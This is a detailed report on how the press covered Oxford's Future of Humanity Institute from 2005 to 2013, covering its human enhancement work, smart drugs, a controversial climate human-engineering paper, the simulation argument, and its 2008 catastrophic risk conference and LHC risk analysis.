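# Media coverage of the Future of Humanity Institute, 2005 to 2013

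## The institute and the record of its press coverage

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a small research group at Oxford University that studied humanity's long-term prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. Journalists had been interviewing its staff for eight years before Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) came out, mostly about subjects other than artificial intelligence (AI). Most people who know of the institute now associate it with AI, largely because of that book.

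### Founding and staff

The money came from James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist whose gift to Oxford created the James Martin 21st Century School, later the Oxford Martin School. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of the institute's longest-serving researchers, gives the original term as three years and the early staff as three salaried researchers besides the director. The staff figure is probably slightly off, since Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* lists four research fellows joining in 2006. Martin's School remained the main funder for years. Its direct funding ended in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*, though Sandberg lists a further £1.2 million through one of the School's programmes between 2012 and 2014.

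Bostrom and Anders Sandberg gave a large share of the interviews. Sandberg, who arrived in January 2006, has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from Stockholm. Both men were publicly known as transhumanists before FHI had a public label, so reporters who wanted to interview a transhumanist at Oxford could approach either. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits, such as ageing. Lomeña (2007) noted in *Interview with Nick Bostrom and David Pearce* that Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association with the philosopher David Pearce, and the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Anders Sandberg* lists "transhumanist" among Sandberg's occupations.

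Toby Ord, a moral philosopher, worked on risk and ethics at FHI, but the press knew him mainly for founding Giving What We Can, a charity-pledge organisation. Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey joined later, in 2011 and 2012, as technical researchers on AI safety. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh was the institute's administrator and later became founding executive director of a sister institute at Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

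### What FHI worked on, and when

Bostrom named three streams of work in his speech at the institute's welcome event. Timelines Wiki lists them as human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for thinking about such large questions. Press coverage partly followed the order in which FHI took them up.

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. It dealt with human enhancement, the use of drugs, devices or genetic changes to raise human abilities above the normal range rather than to treat illness. The Oxford team, made up of FHI and the neighbouring Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, worked on cognitive enhancement, which means improving memory, attention and similar abilities. Sandberg openly says that the researchers produced the "deliverables" the funder required, and that this gave them protected space to pursue the questions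 they cared about more. Many journalists therefore first encountered FHI through a subject that the institute believed in and could also get funding for.

Catastrophe became a second main subject in 2008. The Future of Humanity Institute's conference website defined a global catastrophic risk as one that seriously threatens human well-being on a global scale. Humanity might survive such a catastrophe, but an existential risk is the extreme case. The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* gives Bostrom's definition, in which intelligent life from Earth either dies out prematurely or survives but permanently loses most of its chance of a good future, so a risk can be existential even if everybody lives through it. FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks from 17 to 20 July 2008, and a book of essays with the same title, edited by Bostrom and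 Milan Ćirković, followed in September. Bostrom had written about the subject well before then, but the conference had outside speakers and was an event that reporters could attend.

By 2010 the institute's work on cognitive enhancement was winding down. Sandberg says this was because the staff had come to think that enhancement would matter much less over the coming years than catastrophic risk or AI, though academic and public interest in it was still high.

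The turn to AI began almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on superintelligence, a machine or other mind that far exceeds human intelligence in almost every field, grew into the 2014 book. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI and gave attendees an early manuscript. It then hired Armstrong and Dewey.

Interviewers kept asking about the simulation argument, although it was never one of the institute's work streams. Bostrom published it in 2003, before FHI existed. Its conclusion is that at least one of three claims is true, the third being that we almost certainly live in a computer simulation.

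### The appearances list

The best single guide to this coverage is the appearances list on the archived website of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where FHI logged its staff's interviews, broadcasts, talks and press mentions. A typical entry gives the outlet, a few words on the subject and perhaps a month. Few entries have a link. The staff evidently wrote the entries themselves, because some are in the first person. The 2008 entry for the American magazine *Utne Reader*, for example, reads "Interviewed about my work". Much of the list looks like several people's private logs pasted end to end, which would explain why the same interview sometimes appears twice under slightly different dates.

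The record of the institute's press coverage includes a wide mix of outlets, among them BBC *Newsnight*, Kerrang Radio, the *Chilliwack Times* in Canada and Eton College's student science paper. Iran's Mehr News Agency contacted the institute repeatedly in 2010, once to ask about eastern and western philosophers. The Japanese edition of *The Economist* asked whether political leaders may have legitimate reasons to lie.

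A hand count for this report gives about 410 entries for 2006 to 2013. It covers interviews, broadcasts and press mentions, and leaves out talks, articles by staff, duplicates, and Ord's many appearances for Giving What We Can. Each entry counts once, under what seems to be its main subject.

| Main subject | Entries, 2006 to 2013 (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Human enhancement and life extension | 190 |
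| Catastrophic and existential risk | 45 |
| Artificial intelligence | 30 |
| Simulation argument | 12 |
| Other | 140 |

The rows add up to slightly more than 410 because of rounding. The first row includes transhumanism, ageing, memory editing and doping in sport. "Other" includes human evolution, extraterrestrial life, the future of cities and many entries too vague to classify. Someone else sorting the entries would get somewhat different numbers, since many entries name two or three subjects. A 2013 interview with the magazine *Aeon*, for instance, covered both human extinction and AI. Enhancement would still be the largest category under any plausible sorting, because it has more than four times as many entries as risk and about six times as many as AI.

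The breakdown by year is less certain, because the archived page has lost its year headings. The order of the entries and their months suggest where each year begins, and the Future of Humanity Institute also posted some entries on separate, dated pages, which allow some checks. These pages date the entry for the *Aeon* interview to February 2013, the one for the Eton paper to November 2011, and the one for the BBC science series *Horizon* to August 2010. No comparable evidence separates 2006 from 2007, so the count combines them. There are roughly 60 entries for those two years together, 65 each for 2008 and 2009, 85 for 2010, 60 for 2011, 55 for 2012 and 20 for 2013.

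Compared with the order of FHI's research, these figures show that the press followed the institute's lead on risk but not on enhancement or AI. Entries on risk rose from two or three for 2006 and 2007 to about a dozen in 2008, the year of the conference and the book. Enhancement still accounted for roughly half the entries in 2012, two years after FHI had begun to move on. This is surely in part because Sandberg kept up his own research in the area, and he describes himself as a mainstay of the British media whenever enhancement came up. Entries on AI did not jump in 2011 but stayed at a few a year throughout, so journalists were already asking FHI about AI when the subject was still a sideline there.

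### What the list cannot show

An entry on the list is often evidence only that somebody at FHI spoke to somebody. Some of the interviews may never have reached an audience. In June 2011 FHI logged one for a promotional pilot film called "The Real Limitless", and a 2012 entry for *The Independent* is marked "documentary pitch". A 2009 BBC interview was for an internal training video. A few entries are hardly press at all, such as an August 2010 interview for a charity's "Global Risk Register". The count of 410 includes the pilots and other doubtful cases because the entries rarely give enough detail to exclude them consistently, so it overstates what the public could have seen or heard.

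The institute's record also omits some coverage. It has no entry for an August 2007 *New York Times* article on the simulation argument, which an archived copy of Wikipedia's *Future of Humanity Institute* cites. It has no entry either for the conversation with Bostrom in Vernon's *Nick Bostrum interview* (2007), which took place while Vernon was researching a piece for the *FT Magazine*. Other omissions may be clerical errors. FHI's entry for a British magazine called "Catastrophe" could well be a garbled reference to the journal *Collapse*, whose first volume contained an interview with Bostrom, *Existential Risk (Interview)*.

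The largest known gap in the appearances list is in 2013. That April, the BBC News website ran an article on human extinction that followed interviews for two BBC radio stations. The University of Oxford reports that the article had 1.2 million readers that day, making it the site's most read story. The list includes neither the article nor the interviews. The drop to 20 entries that year is therefore more likely due to a lapse in record-keeping than to a loss of interest among journalists.

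Those 1.2 million readers also show how little a count of entries measures. The list gives a student newspaper the same weight as a BBC front page, and it doesn't record whether a piece was admiring, mocking or wrong. The University of Oxford gives figures for only a few individual items, including the BBC story and interviews in *The Atlantic* and *Aeon*. The figures appear in a case study written to demonstrate the public impact of Bostrom's research, so the university had a strong reason to pick the biggest successes.

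### "Over 5,000" mentions

A much larger number that used to circulate appears in the archived Wikipedia article from about 2019, which describes FHI's researchers as "mentioned over 5,000 times in the media". Because the sentence directly follows one about the institute's output between 2008 and 2010, a reader could easily take the number as a figure for the early years.

The only support for the figure is a footnote to Google News, retrieved on 30 March 2015. It gives no search terms or date range, so nobody can repeat the search. The figure is presumably the number of results on the screen, and such a search can pick up syndicated copies of one story and passing quotations along with real coverage. The retrieval date is a bigger problem, because by then *Superintelligence* had been out for months, and newspapers around the world had written up a study by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne,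 from an Oxford programme linked to FHI, on how many jobs computers might take over. The appearances list has about thirty items from the first seven months of 2014 that seem to concern jobs and automation, more than its total for the whole of 2013.

The figure is worthless as evidence about the years before 2014. The hand count has faults, but another person can at least redo it. The figure could still be correct, since a mention requires much less than an interview, and 410 logged contacts could have produced several thousand mentions if news agencies picked up enough of them.

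### Too much attention?

Sandberg writes that FHI "never had a problem with outreach" and that the staff often worried about too much exposure. He says interviews took time and attention, and sometimes set off "cascades of misunderstanding" about the work. The complaint about time is easy to believe, since the 85 entries for 2010 come to more than three every fortnight, for a group still small enough to fit around one table. Sandberg also says that some members were keen on outreach and saw it as an academic duty, and he was plainly one of them.

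The complaint about misunderstanding is harder to date. Sandberg was writing in 2024 about all nineteen years, and he does not say when the worry began. He illustrates it with four undated headlines, which he blames on the British tabloids, although one comes from *The Telegraph*. They feature hibernating robot aliens, "boffins" wanted to avert an AI apocalypse, fears of human extinction, and rogue machines that pose a greater risk than Covid-19. The last cannot be older than 2020, and the other two about AI seem to date from the years after *Superintelligence*, when FHI was routinely associated with dangerous machines. The headline about aliens could be earlier, though nothing in his account suggests that it is. FHI certainly dealt with the popular papers before 2014, since its list includes the *Daily Mail* on smart drugs in 2010 and *The Sun* on human extinction in 2013.

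## Coverage of human enhancement and the simulation argument

From the start, reporters tended to treat the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and transhumanism as a single story. FHI describes a feature interview with *The Guardian* from about 2006 as being about both. Lomeña began his 2007 interview with Bostrom and Pearce with transhumanism and told them that critics had called them "technoutopian".

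The first cluster of enhancement stories came in October 2006, the year the ENHANCE project began. On 4 October the journalist Martin de Ambrosio wrote about the project under the headline "A un paso de conseguir superhumanos" ("One step away from achieving superhumans"), which went well beyond its research on memory and attention. BBC Radio 4's *Leading Edge* followed on 10 October with an item on the future of thinking, and the BBC News website ran "Science has designs on your brain" the next day. In the same period, the Future of Humanity Institute logged two interviews with *The Times*, one on the ethics of enhancement and one on life extension and whether longer lives are desirable. *The Observer* asked about enhancement technologies and a lecture at the RSA.

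FHI's staff often prompted coverage themselves. On 14 May 2012 *New Scientist* published "Love Machine: Engineering Lifelong Romance", by Sandberg and the Oxford philosopher Julian Savulescu. The BBC World Service and the Swedish news agency TT interviewed Sandberg about love drugs the same day. In March 2010 he gave at least four interviews on memory editing, three of them to BBC radio, around the time of a public debate on the subject at the Wellcome Collection in London.

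The media seem to have covered life extension without any particular event prompting them. Sandberg discussed it on a Swedish television talk show in January 2009, alongside former prime minister Göran Persson, and that December the writer Jon Ronson interviewed him about it for a programme on the fear of flying. Cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that future medicine can revive them, comes up less often. The list has a Swedish youth radio interview, an interview with *Cryonics Magazine*, and a *Sunday Times* piece, apparently from 2013, headlined "Freeze a jolly good fellow".

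### Smart drugs in the spring of 2010

"Smart drugs" are mostly prescription medicines such as Ritalin and modafinil, which treat attention-deficit and sleep disorders. Some healthy people take them to concentrate. They were in the news around the beginning of 2010 because of Barbara Sahakian, a Cambridge neuropsychologist. She wanted universities to debate students' use of them before exams, according to Varsity's *Student use of 'smart drugs' should be investigated, says Cambridge professor*. Harries added in *Peering into the not-so-brave new world of students and substances*, a column for *The Independent*, that Sahakian had raised urine tests as a possible safeguard.

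Sandberg's log has three headlines on the subject from February and March. *Times Online* ran "Bring 'smart drugs' out of the closet, experts urge Government", and Sandberg was presumably one of the experts. Steve Boggan then interviewed him for the *Daily Mail*. In the headline recorded by the Future of Humanity Institute, the newspaper warned that illegal smart drugs, which teenagers were buying online before exams, could have a "catastrophic effect on their health". An Oxford student paper ran "Uni scientist advocates 'smart drugs' for students".

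Sandberg's argument was more conditional than any of these. On the Uehiro Centre's ethics blog, he wrote that the value of such drugs in education depends on what education is for. If it is a competition for grades, the drugs are like doping, and nobody gains anything once everybody takes them. If the goal is learning and a drug helps students learn, then "safe drugs should be encouraged". The student paper's headline comes closest to misrepresenting him because it omits both the condition and the word "safe".

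The *Times Online* and *Daily Mail* headlines give opposite impressions, but they don't contradict each other. Someone who worries about teenagers buying unregulated pills could well conclude that the government should bring the trade into the open. One headline is about experts with a policy proposal, and the other is about children in danger. Sub-editors usually write the headlines, so these are weak evidence of how fairly either reporter treated Sandberg's views.

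In *Smart Drugs "As Common As Coffee"* (*PLoS ONE*, 2011), Partridge and colleagues analysed 142 newspaper articles from 2008 to 2010 about healthy people using prescription drugs for cognitive enhancement. They found that 95% of the articles mentioned at least one possible benefit, 58% mentioned risks or side effects, and only 15% questioned whether the drugs worked.

By that measure the *Mail*'s alarm was fairly ordinary. Bostrom's view was more unusual, because he directed an institute that reporters associated with enhancement, yet he doubted smart drugs more openly than most newspapers did. He told the Oxford Alumni Magazine (2009) that he was "fairly skeptical" about the ones then available. He said coffee, Ritalin and modafinil gave some people short-term benefits, mainly by increasing mental energy and making it easier to concentrate, and he expected the memory drugs under development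 to involve some trade-off.

Opponents of enhancement had noticed the same slant in the press. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Brain Drugs*, apparently from 2009, complained of an "accelerating drumbeat" of calls for legalisation and cited supportive articles in *The New York Times* and *The New Yorker*.

Evidence on how many people took the drugs was thin. When Times Higher Education published *Pills provide brain boost for academics*, nobody had carried out a major British study, although some academics were "surprisingly open" to taking them. Varsity's *Ritalin and Red Bull* cites the paper's own survey, in which almost 10% of the Cambridge students questioned had used such drugs to help them concentrate. The same article quotes an Oxford philosophy lecturer named "Dr. Andrew Sandberg", almost certainly a mistake for Anders Sandberg, on the side effects of caffeine tablets and energy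 drinks.

Sandberg told Schmitt (2014), in *Oxford academic*, an interview for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, that he had been taking modafinil since 2007, so he was already taking it when he spoke to the papers in 2010.

### "Human Engineering and Climate Change"

The angriest reaction to FHI's enhancement work came in March 2012, over a forthcoming philosophy paper. In *Human engineering and climate change*, Liao, Sandberg and Roache (2012) proposed "human engineering", meaning biomedical changes to people that would help them limit climate change or adapt to it. They argued that ordinary behavioural and market solutions might not be enough and that geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the planet's climate, might be too risky.

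Slate (2012) lists the main suggestions. People could acquire a mild intolerance to meat, which would cut emissions from livestock. Parents could have smaller children, who would consume less. Drugs could increase altruism and empathy, and cognitive enhancement could lower the birth rate. "Human Engineering and Climate Change" does not claim that human engineering "ought to be adopted", only that it deserves consideration alongside other solutions. The paper stresses that it would be voluntary, perhaps with tax breaks as an incentive.

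The story spread after Ross Andersen interviewed Matthew Liao, the lead author, for *The Atlantic*. According to Gizmodo, readers downloaded the paper from Liao's website 20,000 times in three days. The environmentalist Bill McKibben tweeted that these were the worst climate change solutions of all time, and others accused Liao and his co-authors of eugenics or called them "environmentalist Nazis". Grist reports that the environmental writer Mark Lynas took the paper for an early April Fool's joke. Months later, Popular Science's *Can We Reengineer Ourselves to Cope With the Effects of Climate Change?* (2012) still described the ideas as "preposterous" by the authors' own admission.

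The institute was hardly visible in this coverage. The *Daily Mail*'s headline began "Planet of the (little) apes" and credited the idea to an "NYU philosopher", Liao. Slate called his co-authors simply "Oxford's Sandberg" and "Oxford's Roache". A blog post from the neighbouring Uehiro Centre, *Planet of the (Little) Apes*, did point out that both belonged to FHI.

Leo Hickman of *The Guardian* asked the authors for their side, and the Future of Humanity Institute dates his email interview with Sandberg to 13 March. Slate quotes some of the replies. Sandberg admitted that while writing he felt he "was to some extent trolling". He explained that philosophers often argue as strongly as possible for ideas they do not personally believe in, to see where they lead. Rebecca Roache instead pointed out that telephones, test-tube babies and personal computers had all once seemed bizarre. She said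 people should reject human engineering only if it proves impossible or its drawbacks outweigh its benefits, not because it seems unappealing at first glance.

These answers are not very consistent. Roache defended a neglected option that might prove promising, whereas Sandberg defended arguing for things one may not believe. A reader who already suspected a stunt would have found support in the word "trolling". Clive Hamilton, who was writing a book on geoengineering, did suspect one. He wrote in The Conversation that he hoped the paper would prove to be a prank, and complained that philosophy seemed to have no "laugh test". The journal's editor had defended the paper as a "Swiftian" thought experiment. Hamilton replied that Swift's proposal to eat Irish babies satirized people's indifference to a famine, while the paper presented its proposal as a legitimate response to the problem.

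The better criticisms concerned the word "voluntary". Mitchell (2012), a board member of the Center for Bioethics and Culture, objected that parents would decide for children who had not consented and often could not reverse the decision. The Uehiro Centre's blogger, who was much friendlier to the authors, agreed. He compared the proposal to parents underfeeding a child to keep it short for the planet's sake, which many people would regard as child abuse.

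One of his readers pointed out that hormone treatment stunts a child who would otherwise have grown taller, whereas parents who select an embryo for shortness have a child who would otherwise not have been born. The blogger accepted that the difference was important but still found the parents' choice troubling.

The proposal is also weaker as climate policy because it is voluntary. By the Uehiro Centre's account of the paper's figures, a generation 15 centimetres shorter would need 15 to 18% less food, but no whole generation would volunteer. BMJ's *A Small Solution for a Big Problem?* (2012), a post on its medical ethics blog, argues that short people suffer some disadvantages in careers and relationships, so parents who choose a short child put that child at a disadvantage if others do not do the same. If everybody chose short children, the disadvantage would disappear, but getting everybody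 to do so would probably take a mandate, which the proposal rules out. *Voluntary Human Engineering, Climate Change, and N-Person Prisoners Dilemmas*, a scholarly reply, similarly concludes that without compulsion the scheme is either unjust or ineffective.

This seems the most damaging objection, and neither of the replies quoted in Slate addresses it. The BMJ post was otherwise sympathetic. Its author argued that anyone who takes geoengineering seriously, despite its risks, should probably consider human engineering too. This was close to the paper's actual claim, which had received little attention in the uproar.

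### The simulation argument

The simulation argument had caused a similar confusion five years earlier, because many readers took an argument about a possibility for a statement of belief. Bostrom (2003), in *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?*, argues that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Humanity is very likely to go extinct before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, at which it would have most of the technology that physics allows.
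2. Any posthuman civilisation is extremely unlikely to run a significant number of simulations of its own history.
3. We are almost certainly living in a computer simulation.

The simulation argument assumes that a computer running the right program would be conscious, which Bostrom acknowledges is not entirely uncontroversial. He estimates that one computer with the mass of a large planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind in a second, using less than a millionth of its capacity. A posthuman civilisation could therefore run an enormous number of these simulations, which he calls "ancestor simulations".

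The rest is simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of civilisations like ours that reach the posthuman stage, and *N* the average number of ancestor simulations that each of those runs. For every original history there are then, on average, *pN* simulated ones. If each history contains about the same number of people, that number cancels out, and the fraction of all human-like minds that are simulated is

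*f* = *pN* / (*pN* + 1)

Suppose that one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman, and that posthuman civilisations run 100,000 simulations each on average. Then *pN* is 1,000, and *f* is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. For *f* to be small, *p* or *N* has to be very small. If posthuman civilisations run only one simulation each on average, *f* falls to about 1%, as in the second proposition. If they still run 100,000 each but only one civilisation in a billion becomes posthuman, *f* is about 0.01%, as in the first. *N* can stay high even if most posthuman civilisations lose interest in running simulations. If one in a thousand still runs 100 million, the average is 100,000.

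Bostrom argues that if a fraction *f* of all human-like minds are simulated, and you have no information about whether yours is one of them, your confidence that you are simulated should equal *f*. He compares this to a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 60% of people carry it and you have never been tested, you should be 60% confident that you carry it. The argument therefore supports a very high probability of living in a simulation only for someone who has already rejected the first two propositions.

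### John Tierney's column

The argument reached a large American audience on 14 August 2007 through Tierney's science column in *The New York Times*. In *Our Lives, Controlled From Some Guy's Couch*, Tierney (2007) wrote that if one accepts an assumption of Bostrom's, which he thought "pretty reasonable", it is "almost a mathematical certainty" that we live in somebody else's simulation.

Tierney first says Bostrom assumes that posthumans *could* build the computers and run the simulations. That would not be enough, since they might choose not to. He states the condition correctly in the eighth paragraph, where he says the logic is inexorable "once you assume that lots of simulations are being run". He then gives the two alternatives, that civilisation never gets the technology or that posthumans decide not to use it, and quotes Bostrom on why they might decline. They might have better ways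 of having fun or of studying the past, or they might have moral objections.

The column contains the whole argument, and a patient reader would have come away with a fair idea of it. Its weakness is that the second paragraph presents it as nearly certain that we live in a simulation, while the reasons for doubt come much later. The column also misleadingly attributes to Bostrom the crucial assumption that somebody runs many simulations. His paper leaves that open, which is why its conclusion has three propositions instead of one.

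Bostrom also told Tierney that his "gut feeling", and "nothing more than that", was that there is a 20% chance we are living in a simulation. Tierney's own guess was higher, perhaps better than even. Bostrom's estimate is consistent with "almost a mathematical certainty", because that certainty applies only if civilisations run many simulations. Somebody who accepts the argument and puts the overall chance at 20% must think it roughly 80% likely that one of the other two propositions holds and the third does not.

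Bostrom had already given this estimate in a chapter for a 2005 book on the *Matrix* films. PopMatters' *Lead Us Not Into Speculation, Nor Excessive Computation* reprints part of the chapter, in which he says that no strong evidence exists for or against any of the three possibilities, so each should get a significant probability. He considers "something like 20 percent" reasonable for the third, that we live in a simulation, though this is a rough judgment rather than a calculation.

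The 20% figure was easy to repeat without the rest of the argument. *I might be a geek's simulation, says transhumanist*, an item on the bioethics news site BioEdge, gives the figure and then explains that highly evolved humans "would no doubt run many simulations". This wording rules out both alternatives to our living in a simulation. The item also quotes Bostrom as saying that we are among the simulated majority "with very high probability", but doesn't reconcile this with the 20%.

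Some coverage dropped the alternatives, but the philosopher George Reisch, who introduced the PopMatters extract, gives the chance that we live in a simulation as "one in five" and then lists all three of the argument's possibilities. He also records that Keith Olbermann covered the story on his MSNBC show and ended the segment by wondering what supporters of intelligent design would make of it.

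After that week's publicity, FHI logged interviews about the subject with the BBC's *Horizon*, *New Scientist* and popular science magazines in France and Sweden. In 2011, the theatre director Jay Scheib based a stage production on the paper.

### Objections to the argument

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, wrote to *The New York Times* the day after the column appeared. The newspaper did not print his letter, and he put it online himself in *The Simulation Hypothesis* (Hibbard, 2007). He objected that the hypothesis is not testable. He wrote that human language lets people pose questions that have no answers, and that we may as well believe that the simulator is called god and occasionally intervenes.

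Bostrom conceded much of this. According to BioEdge, he thinks we cannot find out whether we are simulated, unless perhaps the people running the simulation put up a message telling us. But Hibbard's objection applies to the third proposition taken alone. The claim that at least one of the three is true depends partly on how much computing power a civilisation could have, which is a matter of physics and engineering.

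Others thought the idea was old. In the blog post *NYT Reporter Has Never Heard of Descartes*, Mordaxus marvelled that Tierney could have reached adulthood without wondering whether reality is real, but was otherwise pleased to see a serious newspaper discussing such things. Bostrom had already answered the charge that the idea was old in the 2005 chapter. Descartes's demon, and the modern version in which a mad scientist keeps your brain in a vat, show only that we cannot rule out an illusion, and give no reason to think it likely. The simulation argument assumes that science is right about the world, including about future computers, and derives a probability from that. This is a good answer, and Tierney's comparison with *The Matrix* had made it harder to see.

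Reisch's more technical objection was that there is a fourth possibility, that no amount of computing power can produce a conscious mind. He said Bostrom acknowledged this possibility but left it out of his presentation. The 2003 paper does address it at the beginning, by stating its assumption about minds. Tierney's column doesn't mention that anyone might dispute this assumption, so readers couldn't tell from it that the "mathematical certainty" also depended on a contested view of consciousness.

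### A weapon against transhumanism

The harshest response came from people whose main disagreement with Bostrom was about enhancement. Shanks (2007) wrote about the column six days later in *Is He for Real?*, for the Center for Genetics and Society, which later complained about the "drumbeat" for smart drugs. He quoted the sentence about 20% but none of the reasoning behind it. He wrote that it would be cute from an eight-year-old, but that Bostrom "is paid to think", and that he would want a refund if he were paying him.

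Shanks then listed Bostrom's affiliations, among them the World Transhumanist Association, and mocked a talk Bostrom had given at Stanford on posthuman dignity and the rights of artificial minds. This makes sense as an attack on Bostrom's credibility, since readers who thought him silly about simulations would be less inclined to listen to him about genetic and drug enhancement, but it has no bearing on whether the simulation argument is sound. BioEdge, which was also critical of enhancement, linked the two topics by calling Bostrom a "transhumanist" in its headline, whereas Tierney had introduced him as a philosopher at Oxford.

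## Coverage of catastrophic and existential risk

Coverage of catastrophe depended on an easily missed distinction between disasters that kill a great many people and those that also end humanity's future. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) illustrates the difference with an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which one nuclear war kills 99% of humanity and another kills everybody. With seven billion people alive, the first war leaves 70 million survivors, so the second kills only about 1% more people. Parfit thought the second was much worse, because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and nobody would be left to live on it.

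The threshold for a global catastrophe is far lower than for an existential one. In the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI)'s book, it is roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2009). FHI counted the Black Death, the Spanish flu and both world wars as past examples, all of which humanity survived.

### The Oxford conference of July 2008

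CNN previewed the conference just before it opened. *Humans and Machines Will Merge in the Future* (Farrar, 2008) described a "first of its kind" meeting on topics from nuclear terrorism to superintelligent machines, and devoted part of the story to transhumanism. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, which Bostrom chaired, called the piece "extraordinarily warm" in *Bostrom and H+ profiled in CNN* (2008).

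Reporters often blurred the distinction between catastrophe and extinction. Farrar wrote of "the end of human life on Earth as we know it", which could mean either. EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts* defines catastrophic risks as threats to the whole human species, but Bostrom's examples in it include despotism and economic collapse. Times Higher Education's *University of Oxford* (2008) says the question at the conference was whether the human species will survive the century. In his blog post *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), Sandberg included both categories, describing disasters that threaten "a sizeable fraction of humanity" or the survival of the species.

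The fullest reports came from Ronald Bailey, science correspondent of the American libertarian magazine *Reason*. His first report, Reason (2008), begins with people who expected the world to change when the Maya calendar ran out in 2012, then turns to "secular catastrophists". His *Reason* article *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* reports Bostrom's opening talk and treats "existential catastrophe" as a synonym for extinction, although the term also covers permanent ruin.

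Bailey used the distinction between catastrophic and existential risk better than anyone else. The keynote speaker, Sir Crispin Tickell, had warned about overpopulation, water shortages and the loss of species. Bailey replied by quoting Martin Jenkins of the United Nations Environment Program, who argued that even the direst projected loss of species would not in itself threaten human survival. He also reported that Bostrom urged the audience not to overlook present risks, such as the 15 million deaths a year from infectious disease, because of future ones.

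Bailey disclosed that FHI was paying his travel expenses and had set no conditions on his reporting. The University of Oxford later claimed "extensive coverage" of the conference in five outlets, including *Reason*. In *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford*, Hughes (2008) counts three articles by Bailey, so a good deal of that coverage came from a journalist whose travel FHI had paid for. Judging by what he wrote about Tickell and, later, about Ord, he was still willing to be critical.

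The Future of Humanity Institute also logged interviews about the conference with *New Scientist*, BBC Radio Oxford and the local station FoxFM. *New Scientist* has three nearly identical entries, probably for a single interview. None of the entries includes what the outlet printed or broadcast.

The book may have reached readers before September. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* gives the publication date as 3 July, and Bailey wrote that the conference was launching the book.

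### The participants' survey

The organisers also produced the sort of number that newspapers usually like. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked participants to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. These are some of the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
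| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All causes together | not asked | not asked | 19% |

Participants thought a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but that AI was a hundred times as likely to kill everyone. For AI, the median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction were the same, which suggests that many participants expected a disaster on that scale to leave no survivors. A reporter who treated "catastrophe" and "extinction" as synonyms could easily have misreported which risk participants considered more likely.

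Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and they expected several biases. People who attend a conference on catastrophe are also likely to be more worried about it than other experts are.

The press seems to have ignored the survey at the time. CNN's preview appeared too early to include it, and neither Bailey's second dispatch nor his September article on the conference mentions it. Bostrom cited the 19% in an endnote to his paper on existential risk, but the BBC's 2013 story about that paper left it out. According to the forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?*, a 2018 *Vox* article later cited FHI's study and gave a "5 to 19 percent chance of complete human extinction" by 2100.

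### The Large Hadron Collider

The biggest argument at the conference was about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which was due to start up that September at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. The LHC smashes protons together at very high energy. A few critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, and two lawsuits were filed to stop the collider. CERN's *The safety of the LHC* states that cosmic rays routinely produce collisions at higher energies.

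Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, did not claim to have found an error in the physics. They argued that a safety report gives the chance of disaster only on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. If *X* is the disaster and *A* is the statement that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

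Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of disaster. The possible flaw then contributes a risk of one in a million, so the total risk is about a thousand times the report's figure. Michelangelo Mangano, a CERN physicist who spoke at the conference, put the probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to the legal study *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). With that number in place of one in a billion, the total risk is still about one in a million.

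One flaw in a thousand is a plausible guess. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if all journals faced the scrutiny that the leading ones do. They also point to the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because its designers had overlooked a reaction. The safety case for an earlier collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, took the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without accounting for the fact that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. The collider had been running for five years when Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark pointed this out. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, at less than one in a trillion per year.

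Bailey reported in *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* that Mangano "objected furiously" to Ord's talk and said he could apply the same one-in-a-thousand figure to everything. Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that put humanity's existence at risk. When Bailey asked for another example, Ord reluctantly said he had none. The paper answers the objection better, arguing that dropping a pencil might conceivably end the world, but so might not dropping it, and since nobody can describe how either would do so, the two risks cancel out. The collider is different because its critics could describe how it might cause a catastrophe.

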